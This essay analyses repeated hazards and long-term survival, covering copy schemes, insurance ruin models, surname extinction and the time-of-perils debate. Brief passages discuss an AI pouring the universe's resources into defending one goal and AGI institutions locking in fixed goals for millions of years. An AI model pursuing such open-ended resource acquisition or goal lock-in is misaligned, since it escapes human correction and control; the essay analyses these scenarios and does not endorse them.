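The first premise of the argument from repeated risk is that the hazard stays above some positive level. The uncertain agent has no doubt that this is true, but it can't name any such level with certainty, and its estimate of the hazard keeps falling toward zero for as long as it survives.

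An agent can give an object some chance of lasting forever only if it has some credence that the cumulative hazard is finite. Suppose it has 90% credence in a constant hazard of 1% a year and 10% credence in a falling hazard that adds up to only 0.1 over all time. The object's chance of lasting forever is zero under the constant hazard and about 90% under the falling one, so its overall chance is about 9%. If the object survives 1,000 years, the agent will be more than 99.9% confident that the hazard is the falling one.

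### Risks of staying and risks of moving

The risks discussed so far all grow with the time spent in some condition. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls these *state risks* and distinguishes them from *step risks*, which come with a particular change and end when it is over. Ord and others call step risks *transition risks*. Bostrom's example of a step risk is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

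An agent guarding something can face both ongoing and one-time risks. An archive in a damp cellar is exposed to a little more mould every year, while moving it to a dry vault might carry a one-time 20% risk of losing it on the road. That move would add about 0.22 to the cumulative hazard, which isn't enough to make loss certain, but an endless series of such moves would be. If the archive had to be moved every century at the same risk, then no matter how dry the vaults were, its half-life would be about three centuries.

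Delaying the move can make it safer, but it also exposes the archive to the cellar's risks for longer. Suppose the cellar carries a risk of 0.1% a year, and better packing would cut the risk of the move from 20% to 10%. If the packing takes 50 years to develop, waiting for it raises the archive's chance of reaching the vault from 80% to about 86%. If it takes 200 years, waiting lowers the chance to about 74%, so the agent should move now.

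Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes are state risks for humanity, and there is a long record to judge them by. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) bounded the extinction rate using only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a constant rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million, so they considered higher rates almost ruled out. A rate above 1 in 87,000 would make survival less than 10% likely. Using the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers that 10% threshold to 1 in 870,000.

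This method may be biased because only a species that has survived can study its own record of survival. A long record might be what lucky observers would find even if the extinction rate were high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several ways in which a species might become able to study its own past. If this can happen at any time by chance, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, because under a high extinction rate most of the few species that became observers would have done so early and would see a short record. The method fails only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, because every observer would then see a long record whatever the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought such a fixed schedule implausible.

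Even if natural risk is this low, it may not be falling. At a constant 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have a half-life of about 600,000 years. The bound also covers only dangers that our ancestors faced over two hundred thousand years, so it doesn't limit the risk from newer ones such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

### The time of perils

Some writers think these newer dangers make the present unusually risky, but that the risk will later fall very low. Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) called this period the "time of perils", when a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. In his account, civilisations that survive this period become much safer. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 550 a year, over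 1,500 times the 1 in 870,000 bound on natural extinction.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenged the hypothesis in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). The paper is mainly about the value of reducing the risk, but its argument also bears on how long humanity can expect to last. Many people who worry about extinction estimate the risk at about 20% a century. If it stayed there, humanity would probably be extinct within four centuries. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a constant risk would have to be about 0.007% a century, nearly 3,000 times lower. Anyone who accepts an estimate as high as 20% and also expects a vast future therefore has to believe that the risk will soon fall a long way and stay low.

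Thorstad examined several reasons for expecting such a drop and found them too weak. Settling other planets would protect against an asteroid, but it might come too late for the dangers of the next few centuries, and distance may be little defence against a hostile AI. People might also grow wiser about handling their own power, but Thorstad saw little evidence that they would do so quickly enough, or that wisdom could cut the risk by such a large factor.

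Thorstad also considered an economic argument, from an early version of Aschenbrenner's work on growth, that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, so risk rises for a while and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have. He objected that the model tied risk to how much people consume, while the threats that worry pessimists come from new technology. The later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answers this objection by letting technology itself raise the risk, but it can't show that real governments would improve safety fast enough to outpace that increase.

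Other defenders base the hypothesis on AI. They argue that building a superintelligence is a dangerous transition, but that a successful one would produce a system that could spot and prevent later threats. This gives a clear reason for risk to fall far and stay low. But the argument assumes that the system stays in control, keeps its aims and faces no unmanageable threats of its own. Failure of any of these conditions is itself a risk that could recur for as long as the system exists.

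Defenders can also reply that they don't have to be confident in the time of perils, because the safest hypotheses account for most of the chance of surviving for very long periods. Suppose someone has 90% credence that the risk will stay at 20% a century forever. They give the other 10% to a time of perils in which two more centuries at that level are followed by a 90% chance of permanent survival. Their overall chance of permanent survival is 0.1 × 0.64 × 0.9, or nearly 6%, and all of it comes from the hypothesis they think unlikely. But this result depends on the 10%, and Thorstad's objections are reasons to lower it. At 0.1%, the chance of permanent survival would be about 1 in 1,700.

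## What does it cost to keep the risk falling?

The records of species, companies and empires give little reason to expect risks to fall on their own. An agent that wants what it guards to have a chance of lasting forever will probably have to work to reduce the risk, fast enough that the yearly risks have a finite sum. The resources this takes depend mostly on how much extra protection lowers the risk, and on whether part of the risk remains however much protection is added.

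### Making copies

Sandberg and Armstrong considered an object for which a perfect copy is as good as the original, such as a computer file. In each period, each copy has an independent chance μ of perishing, and the agent then replaces any lost copies from a surviving one. The agent loses the object only if all N copies perish in the same period, which has probability μ^N. If μ is 0.1, the risk per period is 1% with two copies and 0.1% with three, and each further copy divides it by ten.

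A fixed number of copies still leaves a constant risk in each period, so loss is still certain eventually. Nine copies at μ = 0.1 have a joint risk of one in a billion per period and a half-life of 693 million periods. The agent has to keep adding copies to have any chance of lasting forever.

Eubanks (2008) showed in *Survival Strategies* that adding one copy a year is enough to give data a nonzero chance of lasting forever. In his example, a hard drive has an even chance of failing each year. The owner starts with one drive, adds another every year and replaces any that fail. The chance that the data last forever is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%. Most of the danger comes in the first few years, so an owner who started with ten drives would have a 99.8% chance.

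Sandberg and Armstrong proved that much slower growth also works. Let the number of copies in period t be N(t) = log_a(t), so that the agent adds one copy each time the elapsed time has grown by a factor of a. The joint risk is then

μ^(log_a t) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ) / ln a

These risks have a finite sum if b is above 1, which means that a must be below 1/μ.

With μ = 0.1 and a = 5, b is about 1.43. The formula gives 8.6 copies at period one million and 12.9 at period one billion, which round up to 9 and 13. With a = 20, the agent would need only 7 copies at period one billion, but b would be about 0.77 and loss would be certain.

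The formula gives no copies in the first period, so a practical schedule has to start with at least one. Suppose the agent keeps one copy for the first five periods, two until period 25, three until period 125, and so on. The object then has about a 40% chance of lasting forever. Keeping three extra copies throughout would divide every period's risk by 1,000 and raise that chance to 99.9%. With the extra copies included, the agent would have 12 copies at period one million and 16 at period one billion.

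An agent that stopped for good at 12 copies would eventually lose the object, but the object's half-life would be 693 billion periods. Continuing to add copies would avoid that loss and require only four more over a billion periods, though these would make little difference to the object's chance of survival until an extremely distant date.

Copies help even more if each one also becomes safer over time. Suppose the risk to each copy falls in proportion to 1/√t, which is too slow to give a lone copy any chance of surviving forever. If the agent keeps three copies and replaces lost ones every period, their joint risk falls in proportion to 1/t^1.5, which has a finite sum, so it never needs a fourth. Sandberg and Armstrong concluded that the number of copies would still have to grow logarithmically in a case like this, but they rescaled time to make the risk constant, which in effect also makes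 the agent replace lost copies less and less often.

### What each unit of protection buys

The same reasoning applies to walls, guards and reserves. Let s be the agent's *security stock*, the protective assets it has built up, and let h0 be the hazard rate with no such assets. If each unit of stock cuts the hazard by the same proportion, then

h = h0 × e^(−ks)

where k measures how effective each unit is. If s grows like c × ln t, the hazard falls like t^(−kc), and its total is finite as long as c is above 1/k. Independent copies are a case of this, with k equal to ln(1/μ).

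Protection might have weaker effects. Under a power law,

h = h0 × s^(−β)

so doubling the stock divides the hazard by 2^β. The agent then needs s to grow faster than t^(1/β). At exactly that rate, the hazard falls like 1/t, which is just too slow. If β is 2, the stock must grow faster than the square root of time, and if β is 1/2, it must grow faster than time squared.

The table shows what it would take to make the hazard fall like 1/t^1.5. The top row gives the number of units the agent must add after year one, and the other rows give the stock as a multiple of its size in year one.

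| Effect of protection | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit cuts the hazard tenfold | 4.5 units | 9 units | 13.5 units |
| Power law, β = 2 | 180 times | 32,000 times | 5.6 million times |
| Power law, β = 1 | 32,000 times | 1 billion times | 32 trillion times |
| Power law, β = 1/2 | 1 billion times | 10^18 times | 10^27 times |

Sandberg and Armstrong concluded that drastically cutting long-term risk doesn't necessarily require enormous resources. This is right for the top row. In the other rows, a guarding agent could behave much more like the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, which would rather put the whole universe's resources into defence.

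Independent copies or layers of defence give the exponential result because a threat has to defeat all of them in the same period. But a general stock of protection may not work equally well against every threat. Suppose each of many threats shrinks exponentially as s grows, but at its own rate k. As with the clay and granite statues, the most resistant threats make up a growing share of the remaining hazard. If k is exponentially distributed across threats with a mean of 1, the total hazard is h0/(1 + s). That is close to a power law with β = 1, even though each threat falls exponentially. The agent could reduce the hazard faster by targeting the resistant threats, if it knew which they were.

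### Building and upkeep

A security stock also needs upkeep. On the schedule with μ = 0.1 and a = 5, the agent has 13 copies from about period 244 million to period 1.22 billion. In that time it adds only one copy, at the start, but has to replace about 1.3 billion lost ones. The upkeep per period grows without limit, but slowly, from 0.9 replacements at period one million to 1.3 at period one billion.

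Sandberg and Armstrong's own formula for the rate of copying is much less favourable, apparently because of a slip. They wanted the factor R by which the agent must multiply its surviving copies to have enough for the next period. They wrote R × μ × log_a(n) = log_a(n + 1), but μ is the share of copies that perish. The share that survives is 1 − μ, so the formula should be

R = log_a(n + 1) / ((1 − μ) × log_a(n))

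As n grows, R tends to 1/(1 − μ), not to the published 1/μ. At μ = 0.1, this is 1.11 instead of 10. The published limit would also make safer copies harder to maintain, since R would tend to 1,000 for copies with a risk of only 0.1%. The correction doesn't affect the proof about logarithmic growth, and for any μ below one half it strengthens the claim that copying takes few resources.

Upkeep matters most to an agent with a fixed income. Suppose it can spend at most B a year, and each unit of stock costs v a year to maintain. It can never maintain more than B/v units, so under the exponential formula its hazard can't stay below h0 × e^(−kB/v). Because this limit is positive, loss is eventually certain. If upkeep were free, the same income could pay for a stock that grew steadily forever. Under the exponential formula, steady growth is more than enough to leave a chance of avoiding loss forever,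 but under a power law it is enough only if β is above 1. A fixed supply of raw material would rule out endless growth even with free upkeep.

A fixed limit can still allow a very long life. If an agent can afford 12 independent copies at μ = 0.1, doubling its income lets it keep 24 and multiplies the half-life by a trillion. Under a power law with β = 1, doubling the stock only doubles the half-life.

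Falling prices could let an agent pay for endless upkeep with a finite sum. Rosenthal (2010), in *Keeping Bits Safe*, reported that keeping one online copy of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) cost about $1.05 million a year in 2008. The British Library estimated that such costs fell by 30% a year. If this continued forever, all the yearly bills would add up to about $3.5 million, or 3.3 times the first. But Rosenthal warned that the price of disk storage might soon stop falling. Since every copy needs some matter and energy, upkeep can't keep getting cheaper at that rate forever.

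### Living with a danger that never falls

Insurers face a danger that may never diminish. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, which goes back to the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg's work in 1903, an insurer starts with reserves u and collects premiums at a constant rate. Claims arrive at random, at an average rate that never changes, and their sizes follow a fixed distribution with mean m. The insurer is ruined if its reserves ever fall below zero. In *Notes on risk theory*, Martin-Löf and Sköllermo (2011) describe the same claims process and study how ruin depends on reserves and premiums.

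The insurer's prospects depend on the loading θ, the proportion by which its premiums exceed the claims it expects. If θ is zero or negative, ruin is certain, so the version in *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) requires a positive loading. When claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, the chance that the insurer is ever ruined is

ψ(u) = (1/(1 + θ)) × e^(−θu / ((1 + θ)m))

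| Loading | No reserves | Reserves of 10 mean claims | 50 mean claims | 100 mean claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 59% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 91% | 37% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 83% | 16% | 0.02% | 1 in 21 million |

With a 10% loading and reserves of 50 mean claims, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying every claim forever, although the claims never become rarer or smaller. Its reserves grow on average by a tenth of a mean claim with each claim. After 1,000 claims, it will typically have another 100 mean claims in reserve, so a run of bad luck that would have ruined it at the start will do little harm.

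The insurer has to let its reserves grow for this to work. If it paid its shareholders everything above a fixed cap, ruin would be certain again, because every year there would be at least some fixed chance of claims large enough to empty a full reserve.

How an insurer holds its reserves also matters. In the basic model, the chance of ruin falls exponentially with the starting reserves, provided that very large claims are rare enough. *On ruin probabilities in the presence of risky investments and random switching* (2023) describes an earlier model in which the returns on the insurer's money are random, and the chance of ruin falls only as a power of the starting reserves. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo explain that such risks are harder to manage because a change in interest rates affects all of an insurer's capital at once, whereas the insurer can even out individual claims by pooling many policies.

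In Victorian Britain, Francis Galton and the mathematician Henry Watson studied a similar problem with surnames. Galton asked what proportion of surnames would die out if each man had a fixed chance of having no sons, one son, two sons and so on. *Extinction, Persistence, and Evolution* (Jagers, 2011) recounts their mistaken conclusion that all surnames tend to extinction, even in a growing population. They thought people might have expected this result, since "a surname lost can never be recovered".

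To see the mistake, let q be the chance that the line descending from one man eventually dies out. If he has k sons, all k of their lines must die out, which has probability q^k. Averaging over the possible numbers of sons gives

q = p_0 + p_1 × q + p_2 × q^2 + …

where p_k is the chance of having k sons. Setting q = 1 always satisfies this equation, and Galton and Watson stopped there. But if the average number of sons is above one, there is also a smaller solution, and that is the correct one. For example, if a man has a 1/4 chance of having no sons and a 3/4 chance of having two, the equation is q = 1/4 + 3/4 × q^2. Its solutions are 1 and 1/3, so his line has a two in three chance of lasting forever. With ten such men at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is about 1 in 59,000.

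The French statistician Bienaymé had understood the basic result by 1845, but his work was unknown in England, and the mistake stood for about half a century. Galton and Watson took up the problem because so many families were dying out, and Jagers suggests that they found what they were looking for. In Berne, 379 of 487 bourgeois families had disappeared between 1583 and 1783. But even when many lines die out, a line can have a good chance of surviving forever. Jagers calculates that a female harbour seal has three daughters on average, yet her line has a 65% chance of dying out. Most of that risk comes early, while the line is still small.

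Each man's chance of leaving no sons stays the same in every generation, just as the insurer's claims do. But a line that survives usually grows, and a large line is much less likely to die out in a single generation.

This escape also requires endless growth. Jagers proves that a population will eventually die out if its expected size never exceeds some fixed limit and it always has some chance of dying out from any size. He shows how long this can take with a model in which each individual leaves either two offspring or none, and two becomes less likely as the population grows. Once such a population is established, its expected survival time increases exponentially with the number of individuals its environment can support, so doubling that number roughly squares the time. The same holds for an agent whose fixed income pays for a limited number of independent copies.

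### Risks that reach every copy

All of these escapes depend on failures being at least partly independent. A *common-mode risk* can destroy every copy or defeat every defence at once. Eubanks's example is a giant comet hitting the planet where all the copies are. If the yearly chance of such an event never drops below some fixed positive level, eventual loss is certain however many copies there are.

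Suppose that in each period, each copy has a 10% risk of being lost, and there is also a one in a million risk of losing all the copies together. With six copies, the total risk of losing everything is about 2 in a million per period. A seventh copy reduces it to 1.1 in a million, and an eighth to 1.01 in a million. The half-life is about 686,000 periods with eight copies, and no number of copies could raise it above about 693,000. If no available spending can reduce this shared risk, it is a *hazard floor*. Near the floor, eventual loss is still certain, and another copy barely delays it.

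Partial correlation is much less harmful. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a collection in which a fraction of the copies always live or die together, and so count as one. If that fraction is half, the agent needs 24 copies to be as safe as it would be with 13 independent ones. The number of copies still needs to grow only logarithmically. Even if the agent had to square that number to make up for the correlation, the growth would be very slow.

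The system that looks after the copies could also fail, by overlooking a dead copy or replacing it with a faulty one. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent management systems and a further system to replace those that fail. The result would be a tree of copies and managers that grows very slowly in height. They expect common-mode risks to dominate eventually, after which expanding the scheme would not help.

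Rosenthal asks how reliable digital storage must be to keep a petabyte for a century with an even chance that every bit survives undamaged. If random errors were the only danger, each bit would need a half-life of about 8 × 10^17 years, some 60 million times the age of the universe. A test at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found that its storage systems permanently corrupted about one byte in a billion within six months. Rosenthal calculates that this gives a bit half-life of at most 200 million years, more than a billion times too short.

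If errors occurred independently in each copy, this shortfall would be easy to make up. An archive could keep five copies, compare them every month and correct each bit by majority vote. It would then lose a bit only if that bit changed in at least three copies in the same month. At the error rate in the CERN test, the whole petabyte would have about a 98% chance of lasting a billion years with no wrong bits.

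Rosenthal doesn't trust calculations of this kind, because real failures are correlated. The same software bug can damage the data in every identical system. Staff can delete files by mistake, and insiders or outside attackers can destroy them on purpose. Using different kinds of systems makes failures more independent but costs considerably more than running identical ones. He concludes that nobody can calculate how many copies are enough, and that even "throwing money at the problem" can only make failures less frequent. The cost of extra copies also raises the chance that an archive runs out of money.

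His evidence concerns human institutions with limited budgets and the technology of around 2010. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider what might be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values or goals perfectly, far into the future, because digital error correction would make accidental changes extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years. They also argue that AGI-based institutions could, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

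The calculation for five copies supports the claim about accidental changes, as long as errors are mostly independent. Keeping an institution alive and in control is harder. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution facing a constant risk of losing everything must keep that risk to about one in ten million a year. To last a trillion years with the same chance, it must keep the risk to about one in ten trillion a year. Many copies of the same AI could share a flaw, just as identical storage systems can share a bug, and majority voting doesn't help if every copy makes the same mistake. An institution could reduce this danger by using AI systems of different designs, but it would then have to make sure they all pursued the same goals.

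Eubanks is more pessimistic about a system that can change itself. He distinguishes surviving by "being many", which means making copies, from surviving by "being smart", which means predicting danger. Copies don't help if what matters is the original, as with an oil painting. A single system that doesn't copy itself has to keep getting better at predicting danger. To do that, it may have to rewrite its own rules, and it might one day delete the rule that makes it protect itself. Eubanks argues from results in computer science that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary self-modifying program will ever do this.

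That doesn't rule out the kind of stability Finnveden and colleagues describe. As Eubanks acknowledges, a proof about a particular program may still be possible even though no method works for all programs. An institution could therefore accept only changes it had shown to be safe. It would lose some freedom to adapt, and its proofs would cover only the dangers its designers had described correctly.

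The common-mode risks that are hardest to reduce may come from physics. According to some theories, empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, and a random quantum event could start a bubble of the lower state, a process called vacuum decay. The bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy every structure it reached, so nobody could outrun it and there would be almost no warning. Physicists estimate that the wait is likely to be far longer than the present age of the universe, and vacuum decay may not be possible at all. If it is possible, and happens at a constant rate that no technology can reduce, the hazard to everything within its reach cannot fall below that rate.

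Physics also limits how fast a security stock can grow. Sandberg and Armstrong note that an agent can't expand faster than light, so the matter available for copies grows no faster than t^3. If protection follows a power law with β of 1/3 or less, growth at that rate gives no chance of lasting forever. The accelerating expansion of the universe sets a stricter limit, because it will eventually carry the remaining galaxies out of reach and the number of copies will have to stop growing. Eventually, matter itself may become too unstable to store information.

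The same expansion could protect against vacuum decay, since a bubble that started in one distant group of galaxies might never reach another. But groups that far apart couldn't send each other replacement copies either. Each would have to survive on its own limited resources, and if those can't reduce its risk below some minimum above zero, it will eventually fail. An agent that starts from one place can reach only a finite number of such groups, so in time it would lose them all.

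## Which goals make a lower risk worth paying for?

An agent with a hazard floor will eventually lose what it guards, however much it spends. It might still spend a great deal to lower the hazard, or nothing, depending on what it wants from the object's survival. For simplicity, we assume for now that the agent doesn't discount the future, so a year in the distant future matters to it as much as this one.

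### Years, dates and forever

Three agents might guard a statue with a constant hazard rate h. A *year-counting agent* places equal value on every year that the statue stands. A *fixed-date agent* cares only whether the statue is intact on a date T years from now. A *forever agent* cares only whether the statue lasts forever.

For the year-counting agent, each short interval dt adds dt multiplied by the chance that the statue is still standing, e^(−ht). Over all time this comes to

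∫ e^(−ht) dt = 1/h

which is the expected number of years the statue lasts. The fixed-date agent's prospects are e^(−hT). The forever agent's are e^(−X), where X is the cumulative hazard over all time, and with a constant hazard this is zero.

| Hazard per year | Expected years | Chance of lasting one million years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | effectively zero | 0 |
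| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 37% | 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 90% | 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 99% | 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 99.9% | 0 |

Halving the yearly hazard doubles the number of years the year-counting agent can expect the statue to survive. Cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.5% adds 100 expected years, while cutting it from one in a million to one in two million adds a million. Each halving is worth more to this agent than the last, so the agent fits the argument from repeated risk very well.

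A fixed-date agent with T set at one million years behaves differently, because once h is far below 1/T, the remaining risk is only about hT. At a hazard of one in 100 million a year, that is 1%, so perfect safety would add only one percentage point to the chance of success. Halving the hazard helps this agent most at about 1.4 in a million a year, where it raises the chance of success from 25% to 50%. Halving also helps little at much higher hazards. A statue with a yearly hazard of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 has practically no chance of lasting a million years. The agent also has less to gain as the date approaches. With 1,000 years to go, a hazard of one in 100 million a year leaves a total risk of one in 100,000.

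The forever agent gains nothing by moving down the table. If the hazard will always stay above some fixed positive level, the agent's chance of success is zero however much it lowers the risk. It has a motive to reduce risk only if it can make the cumulative hazard finite, and then the motive may be strong. In Sandberg and Armstrong's copying scheme, a forever agent would see no value in stopping at 12 copies, but it would willingly spend resources to keep adding copies and to start with a few extra.

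Loss is certain in every row of the table, so that certainty can't explain why an agent would give something up to lower its risk. The year-counting agent does so because protection adds years, but the forever agent has no reason to, since it is certain to lose whatever it does.

However, the forever agent would give up only if it were certain of the hazard floor. Suppose it has 90% credence in a floor and 10% credence that it can keep the cumulative hazard down to 0.1. If there is a floor, it will fail whatever it does, so it should plan as though there were none.

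Yudkowsky and Soares's AI, which wants to defend one thing until the end of time, could have any of these goals. If it counts years, it has a reason to keep lowering the hazard. If it can estimate when time will end, it has little reason to lower the hazard further once it is very likely to survive until then. Hellman applies the forever agent's standard when he claims that a lower risk of nuclear war wouldn't save civilisation in the long run. If we count years instead, cutting a constant risk tenfold makes civilisation last ten times as long on average.

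### Temporary and permanent protection

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed a simple model of the year-counting goal, with humanity as the object and centuries in place of years. Thorstad analysed it in *High risk, low reward*. Each century that humanity survives has value v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing has value after extinction. Humanity reaches the end of century i with probability (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

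v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, this is only 4v. At 0.1%, it is 999v.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. This raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the future after it, which add up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r, or

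fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also makes the future less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing it completely is worth only v, the value of one century. Ten centuries without risk are worth an extra 10v, because the original risk returns afterwards.

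Thorstad points out that a cut in risk can also be measured in percentage points. By that measure, a cut of a given size is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking 0.1 percentage points off this century's risk is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 0.2%.

If the same fractional cut applies to every century, the new value is v/((1 − f)r) − v, and the gain is

(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r)

At r = 20%, a permanent 10% cut in risk is worth five ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. The gain grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%, though Thorstad knows of no proposal that could eliminate extinction risk for all time.

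If a cut in risk lasts for n centuries, more than one but not forever, its value is that of an equal permanent cut multiplied by the chance that humanity dies out within n centuries at the lower risk. The table shows these values for a 10% cut.

| How long the 10% cut lasts | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% a century | Risk of 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
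| 10 centuries | 0.48v | 0.92v | 1.0v |
| 1,000 centuries | 0.56v | 5.6v | 66v |
| Forever | 0.56v | 5.6v | 111v |

Making protection permanent adds much more value only when what it protects is already fairly safe. At a risk of 20%, protection that lasts ten centuries has nearly all the value of permanent protection, because humanity would probably not last much longer anyway. At 0.1%, it has less than 1% of the value of permanent protection.

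A guarding agent can protect its object temporarily by hiring night guards, or permanently by moving it to a vault that needs no upkeep. Suppose the agent hires guards at the start of each century at a cost c, measured in the same units as v, and they cut the risk by a fraction f while they are there. It can expect to pay 1/((1 − f)r) times before the object is lost. The guards are worth hiring if the total cost is less than the gain from a permanent cut of the same size, which is true when c is below fv, whatever the value of r. The most the year-counting agent would pay for guards each century therefore stays the same as the object becomes safer. The most it would pay for the vault rises as other dangers recede, because the gain from a permanent cut is proportional to 1/r.

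These results assume that the risk is otherwise the same in every century. If the future will be safer than the present, protecting the object now is worth more. In *How bad would human extinction be?*, Muñoz Morán (2023) adapted the model to use years instead of centuries and to let the risk change over time. In one of his examples, extinction risk is 0.22% a year for a century and 0.01% a year afterwards, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 28.6 years of human existence. If the risk stayed at 0.22%, the same five years of protection would be worth about 2.5 years. This is why the time of perils matters so much to people who want to reduce extinction risk.

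Muñoz Morán doubted that human efforts would often greatly reduce risk for more than about 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else might have taken the same precaution a little later. An agent that stayed in charge of what it was guarding could protect it for longer, but would have to keep maintaining that protection.

An agent might also value later centuries more than earlier ones, for instance because a civilisation is growing. Thorstad calculates that if the value of a century rises in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth 10v, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r instead of fv. If the value rises with the square of the number, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r^2. For a 10% cut, these values are 0.5v and 4.5v when the risk is 20%, and 50v and nearly 50,000v when it is 0.2%. For such an agent, even one century's protection becomes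 more valuable as the object gets safer.

### One century's risk and the whole future's risk

A reduction in risk can look tiny or enormous depending on the period it covers. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argued that writers on extinction often overlook this. They calculate the benefit of reducing cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at some point over the whole future, but people today can mostly affect only the risk in their own and nearby centuries.

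Thorstad's main example comes from Bostrom, who in 2013 imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. That allows for 10^16 lives of 100 years each. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would be worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is right, but the 10^−8 has to be a change in humanity's chance of surviving all ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in each century, that chance reaches 10^−8 only if the risk is below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Someone who puts the present risk at 20% per century would need to cut it by a factor of about 100,000, and keep it there for a billion years, to get Bostrom's seemingly tiny improvement.

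This calculation depends heavily on assuming a constant risk. Suppose instead that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. Its overall chance is then one in a million. To add 10^−8 to that, it only has to raise its chance of surviving the first thousand years from 1% to 1.01%. A small reduction in near-term risk can therefore be enough, but only for someone who has reason to think the later risk will be very low.

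The same confusion can make the argument from repeated risk seem stronger than it is. Cutting a yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.01% greatly improves an object's chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only if the lower risk applies in every one of those years. If the agent lowers the risk for only one year, the chance goes up by only about 4 in 100 million. An agent that compared the resources needed for one year's protection with the benefit of 10,000 years' protection would spend far too much.

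Thorstad points out that it is hard to keep later generations to the plan. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, about 100,000 later generations would have to face no risk at all to make up for it. Each generation bears the full burden of its own restraint, while most of the benefit goes to people not yet born. A single agent that lasted and kept its goals could plan for permanent protection more easily than a series of human generations could, because it would not have to persuade its successors, but it would still have to survive the risks it ran at the start.

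### Several dangers at once

Most objects face several dangers, and removing one helps only until another destroys the object. Suppose fire, flood and theft each carry a constant hazard of 1% a year. The total hazard is 3%, and the object lasts about 33 years on average. Removing fire raises this to 50 years, a gain of about 17. Removing flood as well raises it to 100, a gain of 50. If theft were also removed, the object would last forever. Each step removes the same amount of hazard but adds more years than the one before.

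Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, applied this idea to public health. They argued that judging a measles vaccine by how many measles deaths it prevents, as governments usually do, may underestimate its benefit, because a programme against one disease can also affect deaths from others. A child who is no longer likely to die of measles has more to gain from protection against malaria, so the family has more reason to provide it. In an earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) found evidence of such effects in data from a United Nations immunisation programme, between causes of death linked by behaviour and not by biology.

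They also argued that people will try to equalise their risks from different causes, since delaying one cause of death is pointless if another will kill them first. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, objected that this holds only if people know when each cause would kill them. If the hazards are constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by their sum, so reducing any of them helps. The same percentage cut helps more when the hazard is a larger share of the total. For example, an object with a 3% yearly risk of loss by fire and a 1% yearly risk of loss by theft lasts 25 years on average. Cutting the fire risk by a tenth adds about two years, while the same cut to the theft risk adds about eight months.

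Chang also showed that the extra benefit doesn't always lead to extra spending. Money spent on prevention can't be spent on enjoying life, and further years may add less to a person's welfare than earlier ones. If these effects are strong enough, protection against one danger can partly replace protection against another. Only the first effect could apply to the year-counting agent, because it values all years equally.

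The forever agent is an extreme case. If it faces two dangers, each with a constant hazard, it gains nothing from removing only one, but removing both fully achieves its goal.

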